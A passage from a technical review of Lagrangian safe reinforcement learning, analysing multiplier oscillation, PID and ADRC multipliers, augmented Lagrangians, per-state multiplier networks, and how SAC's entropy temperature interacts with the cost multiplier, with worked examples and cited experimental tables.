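Liu and colleagues combine the two signals in an offset, which they estimate as the critic's average minus the average discounted cost of the current epoch's episodes. They use it only when searching for safer actions to guide the actor. If they also subtracted it in the multiplier's loss, and evaluated the same states and actions, the critic's average would cancel out and the multiplier would be updated only from the measured discounted cost. The update would then underweight late costs, because discounting from the start of the episode gives a cost after step 500 less than 1% of its full weight.

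Another peculiarity of the published loss is that it evaluates Q_c at the safer action the search suggests, even though the agent still takes the action it chose itself. Whenever the search finds an action with a lower predicted cost, λ is set from a lower estimate than the critic gives for the action the agent takes.

### Evidence on which signal works better

No published experiment appears to compare the two signals in one algorithm with everything else unchanged. Hogewind and colleagues come closest, but they give no figures. The results of Wu and colleagues count against a general verdict on the critic-based update. They stress that it is vulnerable to errors in the cost estimate, but their own method uses it with a deliberately high estimate and met its cost limits on hard navigation tasks.

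Updating λ from measured costs does not guarantee safety either. In tests by Liu and colleagues, OmniSafe's SAC-Lag had an average cost of 195 on HalfCheetah, with a standard deviation of 389. These figures are almost exactly what would result if one of five agents sped on nearly every step, for a cost close to the maximum of 1,000 per episode, and the other four incurred no cost. The rewards fit the same pattern, with one agent earning about 10,200 and the others about 1,600. If the failed agent also sped during training, its measured cost would have raised λ at every update, so the failure must have come from a multiplier that rose too slowly or an actor that did not respond to it.

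## Why the multiplier oscillates, and the methods that damp it

A multiplier that rises too slowly leaves the agent unsafe for much of its training. If the multiplier changes too fast for the rest of the algorithm to adapt, cost and reward oscillate and may never settle.

The oscillation comes from λ's update rule. λ rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The penalty is therefore heaviest when no further correction is needed, and the cost keeps falling. λ then falls, the reward term regains its influence, and the cost climbs again. λ is at its lowest when the cost crosses the limit and a new violation begins.

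Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recorded this oscillation on a simulated four-legged robot, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. The plain update adds up past violations, which control engineers call integral control, and this lag is typical of an integral controller with badly chosen settings.

### Step size, delay and friction

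In the one-state example, the actor's best action has a cost of 4/(1 + λ)², and λ should settle at 3. Near that value, the cost falls by 0.125 for each unit increase in λ. If λ is off by e, a gradient step of size η changes the error to (1 − 0.125η)e. The error shrinks if η is below 16, but it changes sign at every update if η is above 8.

If the cost reading is one update old, the error e_k after k updates follows

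e_{k+1} = e_k − 0.125η e_{k−1}.

It now oscillates once η exceeds 2, and it grows once η exceeds 8. At η = 4, each cycle takes eight updates and leaves a sixteenth of the error. Older readings tighten both thresholds:

| Age of the cost reading, in updates | λ oscillates if η is above | λ diverges if η is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.125 |

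Off-policy methods often work with old readings, because λ depends either on states from a large buffer or on episodes that have already finished.

λ can also rise much faster than it falls. In this example the cost can exceed the limit by 3.75, but it can never be more than 0.25 below it. With η = 1 and a reading one update old, a multiplier that starts at zero reaches 7.5 after two updates and then needs 30 more to drop below 3.5. At the peak, the agent earns about half the best permitted reward. On the velocity tasks, with a limit of 25 and a maximum cost of 1,000 per episode, the largest upward push is 39 times the largest downward one.

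These figures assume that the actor finds its best action between multiplier updates. A real actor takes small steps, and the two then behave like a weight on a spring. Stooke and colleagues start from an equation that Platt and Barr published in 1988:

ẍ + Aẋ + η g ∇g = 0.

Here x stands for the actor's parameters, a dot marks a rate of change, g is the violation J_c − d, and ∇g is its gradient. The last term pulls the actor back toward the limit. A is the curvature of the quantity the actor minimises, −J_r + λJ_c, and it acts as friction.

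In the one-state example, A is 8 at the solution, so the swings die out. For the robot with two routes, average reward and cost are both linear in x, the probability that it drives through the hazards, so A is zero and the swings never end. With a neural network, the curvature can be negative in places, which makes the swings grow.

### PID multipliers

Stooke and colleagues replace the plain update with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. At each update it computes

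Δ = J_c − d,

I ← max(0, I + Δ),

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_c − J_c,previous)).

If K_P and K_D are zero, the PID update is the original multiplier update with learning rate K_I. The integral term is still needed because the proportional term is zero when the cost equals its limit, so it can't hold the cost there by itself.

The proportional term K_P Δ depends on the current violation and is zero when the violation is zero. It increases the friction by K_P times the square of the cost's slope, from 8 to 8 + K_P in the one-state example and from zero to 900K_P for the two-route robot.

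The derivative term reacts to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. If the cost goes from 15 to 20 under a limit of 25, the proportional term is −5K_P but the derivative term is 5K_D. The derivative term is zero when the cost falls, so it doesn't impede the decrease.

Stooke and colleagues tested the controller with PPO, an on-policy method, in Safety Gym. In all four environments where they compared settings, adding a proportional term reduced the total violation during training over a wide range of K_I. A large K_I alone also removed the oscillation, but the penalty then jumped between extremes and the final reward fell. (In the one-state example a faster multiplier makes oscillation worse. The difference is probably that PPO's policy changes slowly, so a fast multiplier can catch a violation before it grows.)

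Both new terms can cause problems. In the one-state example with a very small K_I, a K_P above 8 makes each correction larger than the error that prompted it. The derivative term is sensitive to noise. With the standard deviation of 24.4 per episode that Liu and colleagues measured for SAC-Lag on a goal task, two separate averages of ten episodes typically differ by about 11 even if the policy has not changed. Because the derivative term ignores decreases, this noise alone would add about 4.4K_D to λ on average. Stooke and colleagues smooth both the proportional and derivative signals before using them.

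The settings also depend on the scale of the reward. If every reward in the one-state example were ten times as large, the correct λ would be 30 instead of 3, and K_P, K_I and K_D would have to be ten times as large to produce the same behaviour. Stooke and colleagues remove this dependence by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length. On a goal task, learning was then nearly identical when they scaled the rewards up or down by a factor of ten.

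The evidence for PID multipliers in off-policy methods is mixed. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three multiplier rules on two navigation tasks. The table gives the share of training spent violating the constraint, followed by the average training cost.

| | CarPush | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, plain multiplier | 66%, 35.0 | 71%, 40.8 |
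| DDPG, PID | 52%, 28.4 | 72%, 40.3 |
| DDPG, ADRC | 47%, 21.6 | 68%, 39.4 |
| TD3, plain multiplier | 81%, 43.4 | 75%, 42.6 |
| TD3, PID | 70%, 38.9 | 73%, 41.6 |
| TD3, ADRC | 41%, 20.7 | 71%, 39.7 |

PID helped on CarPush and made almost no difference on RacecarGoal.

The main change in active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) is to compare the cost with a moving target, which starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to d. This avoids a very large violation signal at the start of training, which would otherwise make λ rise sharply. ADRC also estimates how strongly unmodelled changes are affecting the cost and tries to cancel them. The full rule is a PID controller acting on the gap between the cost and the moving target, with an extra term for the target's acceleration.

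With PPO on RacecarGoal, ADRC cut the average cost from 54 to 30, whereas with DDPG and TD3 every multiplier rule left it near 40. The rule was therefore probably not the main problem for the off-policy agents on that task. One possible explanation is an inaccurate cost critic, because no multiplier rule can correct the direction in which the critic pushes the actor.

PID multipliers have had similarly mixed results in other comparisons. In tests by Liu and colleagues, PID control lowered SAC's final cost on four tasks and raised it on the other four. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and plain multipliers for TRPO, an on-policy algorithm, even after considerable tuning. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that PID control partly damped SAC's oscillations but often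 lowered the final return. It also cites *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez, Plaat and Moerland, 2025) as evidence that PID control often fails to beat the plain update.

### The augmented Lagrangian in CAL

CAL, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, leaves the multiplier's update alone and changes the actor's objective. It subtracts a quadratic penalty, (ρ/2)(Q_c − d)², where Q_c is the average of the cautious cost estimate over a minibatch. In the actor's gradient, this is equivalent to replacing λ with

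λ̃ = max(0, λ + ρ(Q_c − d)).

Suppose λ = 3 and ρ = 10. If the estimated cost is 0.2 above the limit, the actor immediately uses a weight of 5, even though λ has not yet risen. If the estimate is 0.2 below the limit, the weight drops to 1, and at 0.3 or more below the limit it is zero, so cost no longer affects the actor's update. This drop matters as much as the rise, because λ falls slowly and would otherwise keep pushing an already safe agent toward lower cost.

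The quadratic term stops the swings by turning a sudden switch between policies into a gradual one, as the two-route robot shows. Without the term, at λ = 0.2, the robot scores highest by always driving through the hazards, at a cost of 40. With the term and ρ = 0.01, it scores highest by doing so 72% of the time, at an average cost of 31.7. Raising λ by ρ times the violation then gives 0.267, the value at which the robot takes each route half the time and meets its limit of 25. In the one-state example, ρ = 10 raises the largest stable step size for λ from 16 to 36.

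Wu and colleagues support the method with an argument about energy, which they define as

E = ‖π̇‖² + ½λ̇²,

where π̇ and λ̇ are the speeds at which the policy and the multiplier are changing. They show that the energy changes at the rate −π̇ᵀAπ̇, where A is the friction matrix with the penalty's contribution included. If ρ is large enough, A is positive near a locally optimal policy, so the policy and multiplier slow down as they approach it. (The appendix gives λ̇ the wrong sign. The terms cancel as claimed if λ rises with the violation.)

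The proof requires the constraint to be active at the optimum with a positive multiplier, and the Lagrangian to have the curvature needed for an optimum in directions that leave the cost unchanged. It also assumes that training is a smooth, continuous process and that the cost estimate is a fixed function of the policy. A real agent takes noisy steps while its critics are still changing, so the proof gives a reason to expect damping but doesn't guarantee it.

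The experiments are more persuasive. Without the quadratic penalty, cost and reward oscillated severely, and both final reward and constraint satisfaction were worse. A larger ρ reduced the oscillation but slowed the growth of reward. On the hopper and PointButton2 tasks, adding the penalty made results more consistent across six random seeds and led to fewer violations, even compared with a version that had no penalty but a much more cautious cost estimate.

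CAL still requires tuning ρ, which Wu and colleagues set to 10 on most tasks, 100 on Ant, and 1,000 on HalfCheetah and the humanoid. A large ρ also makes the actor more sensitive to errors in the cost estimate. At ρ = 1,000, an error of 0.01 in the average estimate changes the weight on cost by 10. An augmented Lagrangian does not always help as much as it did in CAL. Zhang, Yang and colleagues added one from an on-policy method to SAC and found that it only partly reduced the fluctuations and often lowered the return.

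### One multiplier for each state

A single multiplier controls only an average. The feasible actor-critic, which Ma and co-authors introduced in 2021, instead requires the expected future cost V_c(s) to stay within the limit from every state, and a neural network λ_w(s) supplies a separate multiplier for each one. Its weights w follow the gradient

w ← w + η E[(V_c(s) − d) ∇_w λ_w(s)].

According to Zhang, Yang and colleagues, Ma and co-authors acknowledge noticeable oscillation as a main limitation of their method.

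A multiplier network makes the oscillation worse because states share weights. For example, a network with one weight might compute λ(s) = wφ(s), where the feature φ is 2 in a hazardous state and 1 in a safe state nearby. If only the hazardous state violates its limit, by 1, its multiplier should rise by η and the safe state's should not change. Instead, the gradient step changes w by 2η, which raises the hazardous state's multiplier by 4η and the safe state's by 2η. Once the policy avoids a hazard, the network also trains on fewer states near it, so the penalty there may fade while the hazard remains.

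SAC-ALaM, the algorithm of Zhang, Yang and colleagues, combines SAC with a multiplier network and CAL's type of quadratic penalty. The actor's weight on cost is now max(0, λ(s) + ρ(V_c(s) − d)), calculated separately for each state. Every 200 actor updates, the algorithm sets a target for the multiplier,

λ_target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρ(V_c(s) − d)),

and trains the network to match it by regression, with five gradient steps on the squared error. In the one-weight example, an exact least-squares fit to the intended changes would raise the hazardous state's multiplier by 0.8η and the safe state's by 0.4η. The overshoot disappears, but some of the penalty still spills over because one weight cannot separate the two states. A larger network could do better.

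The regression differs from ordinary gradient ascent only if the target stays fixed for several steps. On the first step, both methods move the weights in the same direction wherever the target is positive.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge and that any policy the algorithm settles on is optimal. The proof assumes that the networks can represent any function, that the actor solves its problem completely before each multiplier update, and that reward is concave and cost convex in the policy. Convexity fails in simple driving problems, because steering left or right around an obstacle is safe but the average of the two actions drives straight into it.

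The SAC-ALaM experiments used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five random seeds and four million steps per run. The limit on discounted cost from each state was 0.1, which corresponds to about 1 per 1,000-step episode if the cost is spread evenly. SAC-ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost. SAC-Lag and a SAC version of the feasible actor-critic both oscillated strongly, and the feasible actor-critic was also too cautious to earn much reward on the button tasks. Replacing only SAC-ALaM's regression step with gradient ascent increased the oscillation. This is evidence that the regression step reduces oscillation, but the paper reports no matching test for the quadratic penalty.

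The trained multipliers also make physical sense. On the goal task, they were high inside obstacles and low in open space. At higher speeds, they rose around the obstacles, where the robot needs more room to brake, and fell inside them, because a fast robot leaves sooner. By contrast, the feasible actor-critic's network produced high multipliers almost everywhere at high speed.

### Guiding the actor with lower-cost actions

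Liu et al.'s SGPC targets the phase of the cycle in which λ falls and the agent drifts back over the limit. It adds a second pressure to stay within the limit, which does not fade.

For each state in the minibatch, the algorithm takes the actor's action a and samples small random changes to it, 15 on velocity tasks and 63 on navigation tasks. It then picks the change Δa, possibly zero, that minimises

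0.1‖Δa‖₁ + max(0, Q_c(s, a + Δa) − d),

where ‖Δa‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes in each component of the action. (In practice it first subtracts an estimate of the critic's offset from Q_c.) Suppose that the discounted limit is 2.5 and that the actor's action has a predicted cost of 2.9, which gives a score of 0.4. A change of total size 0.5 that lowers the predicted cost to 2.6 scores 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, so it is the better choice. The actor's loss includes a term μ‖Δa‖₁ that pulls its own output toward the safer action.

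The weight μ is a second multiplier that grows in proportion to the average size of Δa and never decreases. While the critic predicts that every action is within the limit, Δa is zero and μ has no effect. If the actor exceeds the limit again, μ takes effect at its previous value, whereas λ would have to build up from a lower one.

The new constraint is stricter than the original because it applies to each state and action instead of an average. Liu and colleagues prove that the best policy for the original problem is also the best for the new one if it satisfies the new constraint. A policy that incurs all its permitted cost in a few valuable states may violate that constraint. The guidance also depends on the cost critic. If the critic underestimates the cost of a dangerous action, the search finds nothing to improve and μ has no effect.

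The ablations cover three tasks. Each entry gives the average reward, with the undiscounted cost per episode in brackets, for a limit of 25.

| | Ant | Walker | PointGoal1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, full method | 2,886 (7.0) | 2,831 (1.5) | 25.6 (12.6) |
| SAC, no guidance | 1,331 (22.1) | 917 (26.4) | 20.5 (22.4) |
| SAC, no μ term | 1,580 (15.5) | 861 (14.0) | 20.5 (20.0) |
| TD3, full method | 2,201 (5.0) | 2,851 (11.7) | 23.3 (9.6) |
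| TD3, no guidance | 2,544 (20.3) | 2,655 (12.4) | 23.5 (24.1) |
| TD3, no μ term | 903 (30.2) | 2,815 (27.6) | 23.3 (26.1) |

The guidance raised reward and lowered cost on all three tasks with SAC. With TD3, it clearly lowered cost on two tasks, but on one of them, Ant, it also lowered reward by 13%. It changed little on the walker. Removing only the μ term raised costs in every case. No test compared μ with a version that can decrease, so it remains unclear how much of the benefit comes from never letting μ decrease.

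Liu and colleagues also use the standard actor loss for half of the total. Without it, the SAC version's average cost on the walker rose to 51.3, twice the limit, so the guidance does not replace the ordinary update.

The number of sampled actions had an erratic effect. On the hopper, the SAC version had an average cost of 4.0 with the default 16 candidates (including "no change"), 41.9 with 64 and 1.0 with 1,024. On PointGoal1, the default of 64 gave a reward of 25.6, while 16, 256 and 1,024 all gave about 20, with a standard deviation of about 10. One failed run out of five would produce those lower results, so part of the default's advantage may be luck.

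### Tuning the limit and temperature during training

*Meta SAC-Lag* (Honari, Soufi Enayati et al., 2024) keeps the plain gradient update for λ but also learns the cost limit d and the temperature α, to reduce the tuning that SAC-Lag needs.

It does so with meta-gradients, which measure how a small change in a setting would have altered the result of the latest training step. A slightly higher d gives a slightly lower λ at the next multiplier update, which reduces the actor's penalty and so changes the policy. The algorithm updates the multiplier and then the actor, evaluates the new policy on a fresh batch of states, and uses the chain rule to compute the gradient with respect to d. It then adjusts α to increase Q_r − λ(Q_c − d) at the states where episodes begin.

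The algorithm moves the limit d in the direction that increases E[λQ_c − Q_r], which makes the new policy look worse, because Honari and colleagues want the limit to reflect the policy's worst-case performance. In the one-state example, this objective does not determine a unique limit. Once the actor has found the best action for the current λ, a tiny change in the action leaves its score unchanged, so the gradient on d is zero. The agent could settle at a = 0.5 with a limit of 0.25 or at a = 1 with a limit of 1, depending on the starting values and learning rates.

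In the experiments, each episode ended at the first violation, and Q_c estimated the discounted probability of a violation. The cost discount factor was 0.6, so a violation ten steps ahead had less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one. The limit started at 1, which imposes no constraint, and generally settled quickly. The table compares the method with SAC-Lag at a fixed, hand-tuned limit, with results averaged over training. Brackets show the share of episodes that ended in a violation.

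| Task | SAC-Lag | Meta SAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with a speed limit | 956 (42%) | 813 (49%) |
| Closing a drawer | 2.2 (69%) | 63.1 (20%) |
| CarCircle2 | 11.7 (10%) | 13.8 (31%) |
| Pushing a box without toppling it | −6.6 (66%) | 7.5 (0.4%) |
| Turning an egg in a robotic hand | 128.7 (21%) | 115.4 (11%) |

Meta SAC-Lag improved both return and safety on two tasks, but worsened both on the humanoid. On CarCircle2 it achieved higher reward but tripled the violation rate. A learned limit may be useful when nobody knows what limit to set, as with an abstract failure probability. It is unsuitable when someone else sets the limit, such as a robot's owner who will accept 25 steps of hazard contact, because the algorithm can satisfy the constraint by changing the limit.

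## How SAC's entropy term interacts with the safety multiplier

Ordinary SAC-Lag keeps SAC's rule for adjusting the temperature α, so it adjusts two multipliers at once. α rises when the policy's entropy falls below its target, and the safety multiplier λ rises when the policy's expected cost exceeds its limit. Yang and colleagues write out the joint problem in their paper on guided safe exploration, with a separate descent step for each multiplier. Neither step accounts for the other, although both constraints apply to the same policy.

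### The ratio of λ to α

In a problem with one state, the actor maximises the average of Q_r − λQ_c plus α times the policy's entropy. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to

exp((Q_r(a) − λQ_c(a))/α).

Cost lowers an action's probability through the ratio λ/α, where λ is the safety multiplier and α is the entropy temperature. If α doubles while λ stays the same, the cost penalty and the reward each have half their former effect.

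A two-action example shows the consequences. It is only an illustration, and its numbers come from no experiment. The risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the safe action has 0 and 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.1, so the agent may take the risky action 10% of the time. By the formula, the odds of the risky action are exp((1 − λ)/α) to 1. At the limit these odds are 1 to 9, and the logarithm of 1/9 is −2.197, which gives

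λ = 1 + 2.197α.

Without an entropy bonus, the multiplier λ would have to reach 1, the reward gained per unit of extra cost. With the bonus, it has to reach 1.44 if α is 0.2 and 3.20 if α is 1. At α = 1, more than two-thirds of λ only offsets the entropy bonus, so a large final λ is no longer evidence that the limit greatly reduces reward.

Problems arise when α changes faster than λ. Suppose λ has settled at 1.44 and α rises from 0.2 to 1. Until λ rises enough to compensate, the agent takes the risky action 39% of the time, at almost four times the permitted cost. If α instead falls from 1 to 0.2 while λ is still 3.20, the agent practically never takes the risky action. The cost can be at most 0.1 below the limit, so with a learning rate of 0.01, λ needs at least 1,760 updates to fall to 1.44.

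### An entropy target that conflicts with the cost limit

Suppose the cost limit allows a policy to take the risky action at most 10% of the time, which gives an entropy of at most 0.325 nats. If the target entropy is 0.5 nats, the policy must take the risky action at least 20% of the time, at twice the permitted cost, so no policy can satisfy both constraints. When the probability is between 10% and 20%, the policy is both too costly and not random enough, so both multipliers rise. Each cancels part of the other's effect, and they grow without bound.

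The learning rates determine which constraint the agent violates more. With equal rates and plain gradient steps, the probability of the risky action settles at about 17%. Many implementations instead update the logarithm of α, as *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (Kobayashi, 2023) describes. α can then grow in proportion to its size, so it outpaces λ and the probability approaches 20%. An upper bound on λ has the same effect, because α keeps rising after λ has stopped. As α grows, the reward stops mattering because its weight in the formula is 1/α.

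SAC's entropy target usually applies to the average over many states, so a robot's policy can be less random beside a hazard and more random in open space. The target conflicts seriously with the safety constraint when safe actions are scarce almost everywhere. The usual target is −1 for each action dimension, with actions scaled to run from −1 to 1. A policy spread evenly over a band of width w has an entropy of ln w, so a target of −1 requires a band 0.37 wide, or 18% of the range. If the safe band is narrower than that in most states, a policy that stays inside it cannot reach the target.

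### How entropy steadies the multiplier

The entropy term also helps λ settle. Without it, the robot with two routes switches back and forth forever. With a positive α, the robot shifts gradually between routes as λ changes, and it can settle at its limit if the steps in λ are small enough. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) proves more generally that adding entropy to the objective makes the best score obtainable at each λ a smooth function of λ, under an assumption about how often policies visit each state. Methods that use this smoothness can converge faster than methods for functions with kinks.

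The benefit shrinks as α falls. In the two-action example, a unit increase in λ lowers the cost by 0.09/α near the limit, so the largest stable step size for λ is about 22α, or 22 at α = 1 and 0.22 at α = 0.01. Raising the temperature α makes λ steadier but also larger, and a larger λ magnifies the cost critic's errors.

### Entropy in the reward critic

Ikemoto and Ushio point out that the reward critic in their constrained SAC estimates the return plus the entropy of later actions. It therefore gives extra value to actions that lead to states where the agent can act randomly with little loss. The cost critic correctly excludes entropy, because the limit applies only to cost.

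We can add a second step to the two-action example, with γ = 0.99 and α = 1. If the risky action leads to a state with two equally good choices, the agent earns a further 0.69 in entropy there, and λ has to rise from 3.20 to 3.88 to hold the cost at its limit. If the safe action leads to that state instead, a λ of 2.51 is enough. So the entropy bonus can raise or lower the λ needed to meet the constraint, depending on which action leaves the agent with more good choices.

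Unlike the safety multiplier λ, the entropy temperature α also appears in the reward critic's target. A change in α affects the actor immediately through the entropy term in its loss, but the critic fully reflects the new value of future entropy only after many bootstrapped updates.

*Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment* (You, 2023) argues that the critic's target is also missing a term. Deriving SAC from its minimum-entropy constraint gives an extra −αH̄ at each step, where H̄ is the target entropy, but the published algorithm omits it. According to the paper, this omission should cause too little exploration when H̄ is negative, as it usually is. That claim seems too strong for a task that never ends, because at a fixed α the omission shifts every value by the same amount and doesn't change which action is chosen. The paper's only illustration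 is a pendulum task run with one random seed.

Omitting You's term matters more when a violation ends the episode, as in the Meta SAC-Lag experiments. Without the term, a robot with eight motors and an entropy of −8 receives an entropy bonus of −8α at every step. At α = 0.1, this subtracts 0.8 from the reward each time, so a violation that ends the episode early looks better than it should. With the term, the bonus is α times the difference between the entropy and its target, which averages zero once the policy reaches the target.

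### Random actions beside a hazard

SAC collects data with sampled actions, and near a hazard the randomness itself causes cost. A Gaussian policy with an entropy of −1 per dimension has a standard deviation of about 0.09. Suppose one action sets the robot's distance from a hazard's edge, in the same units. If that distance averages 0.1, the robot enters the hazard on 13% of its steps. The usual cost limit of 25 per 1,000 steps allows only 2.5%, so the robot would have to keep an average distance of about 0.18.

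When the policy is evaluated with its mean action, the robot passes at exactly 0.1 or 0.18 and incurs no cost either way, so test results are the same for a policy that met its limit in training and one that exceeded it fivefold. If λ is updated from the training cost, it pushes the robot out to 0.18, and the deployed robot keeps a margin it may not need. In OmniSafe, the measured episode costs drive λ up even though the cost critic, which assumes mean actions, provides the actor with little information about the noise.

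### Evidence that entropy keeps policies away from danger

That extra margin can help if something disturbs the robot after training. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) argues that entropy creates such a margin by itself. If an agent must avoid failure with certainty, its entropy in any state is at most the logarithm of the number of actions that keep it safe. States beside a cliff have fewer such actions, so an agent that values future entropy tends to stay away from them.

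They first solved a small grid world with a cliff, in which the agent received a reward of −1 per step until it reached the far side. At higher temperatures, the most likely path ran farther from the cliff and took longer. They then trained SAC on two simulated tasks at several fixed temperatures, with a fixed penalty for failure and no learned λ. In testing, they used the policy's most likely action and added random disturbances that were absent in training.

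On the first task, the agent had to balance a pendulum while the reward favored a 40° lean, which its motor was too weak to hold. Agents trained at higher temperatures (α) stayed closer to upright. With disturbances of up to 1.5, raising α from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of episodes without failure from 0% to 100%. On the hopper, with disturbances of up to 0.6, raising α from 0.1 to 0.8 increased that share from 19% to 82%. The hopper also moved more slowly, and in some runs it learned to stand still.

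These tests measure the robustness of a finished policy and leave out the drawbacks of training it, where the results are less favourable. With any positive α, the sampled policy gives every action some probability, so it can never be perfectly safe. In the grid world, raising α at a fixed penalty made the sampled policy less safe, and a high enough temperature outweighed any penalty. Massiani and colleagues conclude that the penalty has to grow with the temperature. A learned λ would do this automatically, as λ = 1 + 2.197α shows for two actions, provided it adjusts as quickly as α and the two targets are compatible.

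### Evidence that entropy misleads the agent

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows how the same preference for freedom of action can make an agent fail. Its toy problem starts with a choice between a good state and a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward of 1, and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The agent does best by choosing the good state and then an action near zero.

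At α = 1, however, SAC chooses the bad state. Ignoring discounting, the good state is worth 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.61 with entropy included, because only a band of actions 0.2 wide is usable there. The bad state is worth −1 + ln 2 = −0.31, because the agent can act uniformly at random. By this calculation, the preference reverses once α drops below about 0.87. PPO, trained on the plain reward, learned to choose the good state. The paper also proves that for any task, one can add states that leave the task's best policy unchanged but make the policy that is optimal under SAC's objective as bad as the worst one available.

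In simulation, SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor through its four rotor speeds and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better on a two-link arm, a navigation task with a wall and the hopper. In one state where the vehicle was about to leave its path, SAC's critic gave high values to a broad range of actions. A second critic, trained on the same stored data without the entropy bonus, identified a small region of good actions that would steer the vehicle back. The data was therefore good enough to identify these actions, but the entropy bonus had obscured them.

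None of these experiments had a cost limit or a λ, but they are still relevant to SAC-Lag. Together with the results of Massiani and colleagues, they suggest that entropy keeps an agent away from failure when danger limits its choice of actions, but draws it toward failure when every action afterwards is equally bad, because the agent can then act randomly at no further loss. Hazards in Safety-Gymnasium neither end the episode nor restrict the robot's movements, so a robot inside one keeps collecting its entropy bonus, and the penalty on cost has to outweigh that bonus.

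### Experiments with a cost constraint

No published ablation appears to vary α or the target entropy in SAC-Lag while holding everything else fixed, although a few experiments come close. The case for a harmful interaction therefore relies more on argument than on measurement.

Yang and colleagues trained a constrained SAC agent with no task reward, only a fixed entropy bonus and a learned safety weight. The agent was safe but explored only a small area. It ranged more widely when they added a reward for moving. Random motor commands largely cancel out, so a robot can have high action entropy without travelling far. The agent may therefore have been safe more because it stayed in a small area than because it avoided hazards.

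Comparing two of Honari and colleagues' baselines comes closer to an ablation. Both were constrained SAC agents with the same penalised objective, cost limit and starting multiplier, but one tuned α by SAC's rule and the other by a metagradient. The table gives the return during training, with the share of episodes that ended in a violation in brackets.

| Task | SAC's rule for α | Metagradient rule for α |
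|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with a speed limit | 691 (57%) | 436 (91%) |
| Closing a drawer | −67.2 (89%) | −29.9 (85%) |
| CarCircle2 | 12.7 (32%) | 12.4 (24%) |
| Pushing a box without toppling it | 6.6 (6%) | 7.6 (0.7%) |
| Turning an egg in a robotic hand | 121.5 (23%) | 125.0 (17%) |

Replacing SAC's rule lowered the violation rate on four tasks but raised it sharply on the humanoid, so the effect of the rule depends on the task.

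A result from another kind of algorithm suggests that entropy can help an agent satisfy the constraint. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restricts which actions a SAC agent may take at each step. Removing the agent's entropy term increased violations on all tasks but one. It also made the agent struggle to learn on every task, so the violations may simply reflect poor learning.

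### Ways to loosen the coupling

The simplest remedy is a lower target entropy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests a more conservative target for safety-critical control, or a separate safety layer. In the two-action example, any target below 0.325 is compatible with the limit. Lowering the target reduces exploration, and probably also the robustness that Massiani and colleagues observed. A fixed α also prevents the runaway, since λ then has a definite value to settle at, but α must be chosen to suit the scale of the reward.

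Kobayashi treats the target entropy H̄ as a true lower bound. SAC's derivation requires an entropy of at least H̄, but the usual rule lowers α whenever entropy is above H̄, so in practice entropy ends up almost exactly at H̄. The revised rule targets H̄ + Δ(s), where a neural network sets the non-negative slack Δ for each state. When the slack fits the policy's entropy poorly, training improves the fit, and otherwise it gradually shrinks the slack. Entropy can then be low in states where the task needs precision and high elsewhere.

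Across 24 random seeds per task, the modified agents had higher entropy and were more robust when random actions replaced some of their own. Without such disturbances, they sometimes earned less reward, especially on one version of HalfCheetah, and lowering the bound to about −1.3 per action dimension reduced this shortfall. On a real robot arm, the modified agent exceeded a tracking-error threshold 1.8% of the time while a person moved the arm, compared with 2.7% for ordinary SAC, though results varied widely between trials. The reward penalised these errors, and no experiment included a cost limit or λ.

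Variation between states is the main appeal for SAC-Lag. A lower bound does not by itself resolve a conflict with the cost limit, since a bound of at least 0.5 is as impossible to meet in the two-action example as a target of exactly 0.5. By raising average entropy, the bound could also increase both the constraint cost incurred by exploration and the λ needed to contain it.

Meta SAC-Lag tunes the temperature α to maximise the penalised value of the policy's mean action, rather than treating α as a dual variable, so the policy has no entropy target to meet alongside the cost limit. α usually ended lower than it did under SAC's update rule. Honari and colleagues suggest that the lower α favours exploitation and prevents further violations, but the method also learns its cost limit, so its results do not isolate the effect of α.

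Zhang, Chang and Gao built SAC-AdaEnt to test their explanation. It trains one reward critic with entropy and one without. Where the two critics' values for the available actions differ strongly, the actor uses the critic without entropy. This mostly corrected the mistakes in controlling the vehicle and the quadrotor. They do not propose it as a practical algorithm, because comparing the critics across all actions is unrealistic with many action dimensions.

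Another option is to reduce the entropy bonus after a violation. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) multiply all later reward and entropy by a factor that falls with each violation. If that factor is exp(−0.5c), a violation with c = 1 reduces both to 61% of their value, so the agent gets less entropy bonus from the states that follow. However, this SAC variant, AS-SAC, constrains a probability of survival and does not in general enforce a limit on total cost.

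*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) keeps both multipliers but splits the entropy term between the task objective and the constraint, which requires its SAC-based agent to stay close to demonstrations of safe behaviour. An adjustable parameter sets the split.

TD3-Lag avoids the coupling because its deterministic actor has no entropy term and no α, but it also loses the smoothing that entropy gives to λ. It still needs action noise for exploration, and near a hazard that noise adds cost just as SAC's does. However, the size of the noise is a fixed setting, so no second multiplier raises it while λ is pushing the cost down.

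## Limiting cost while the agent collects data

### Training cost and test cost

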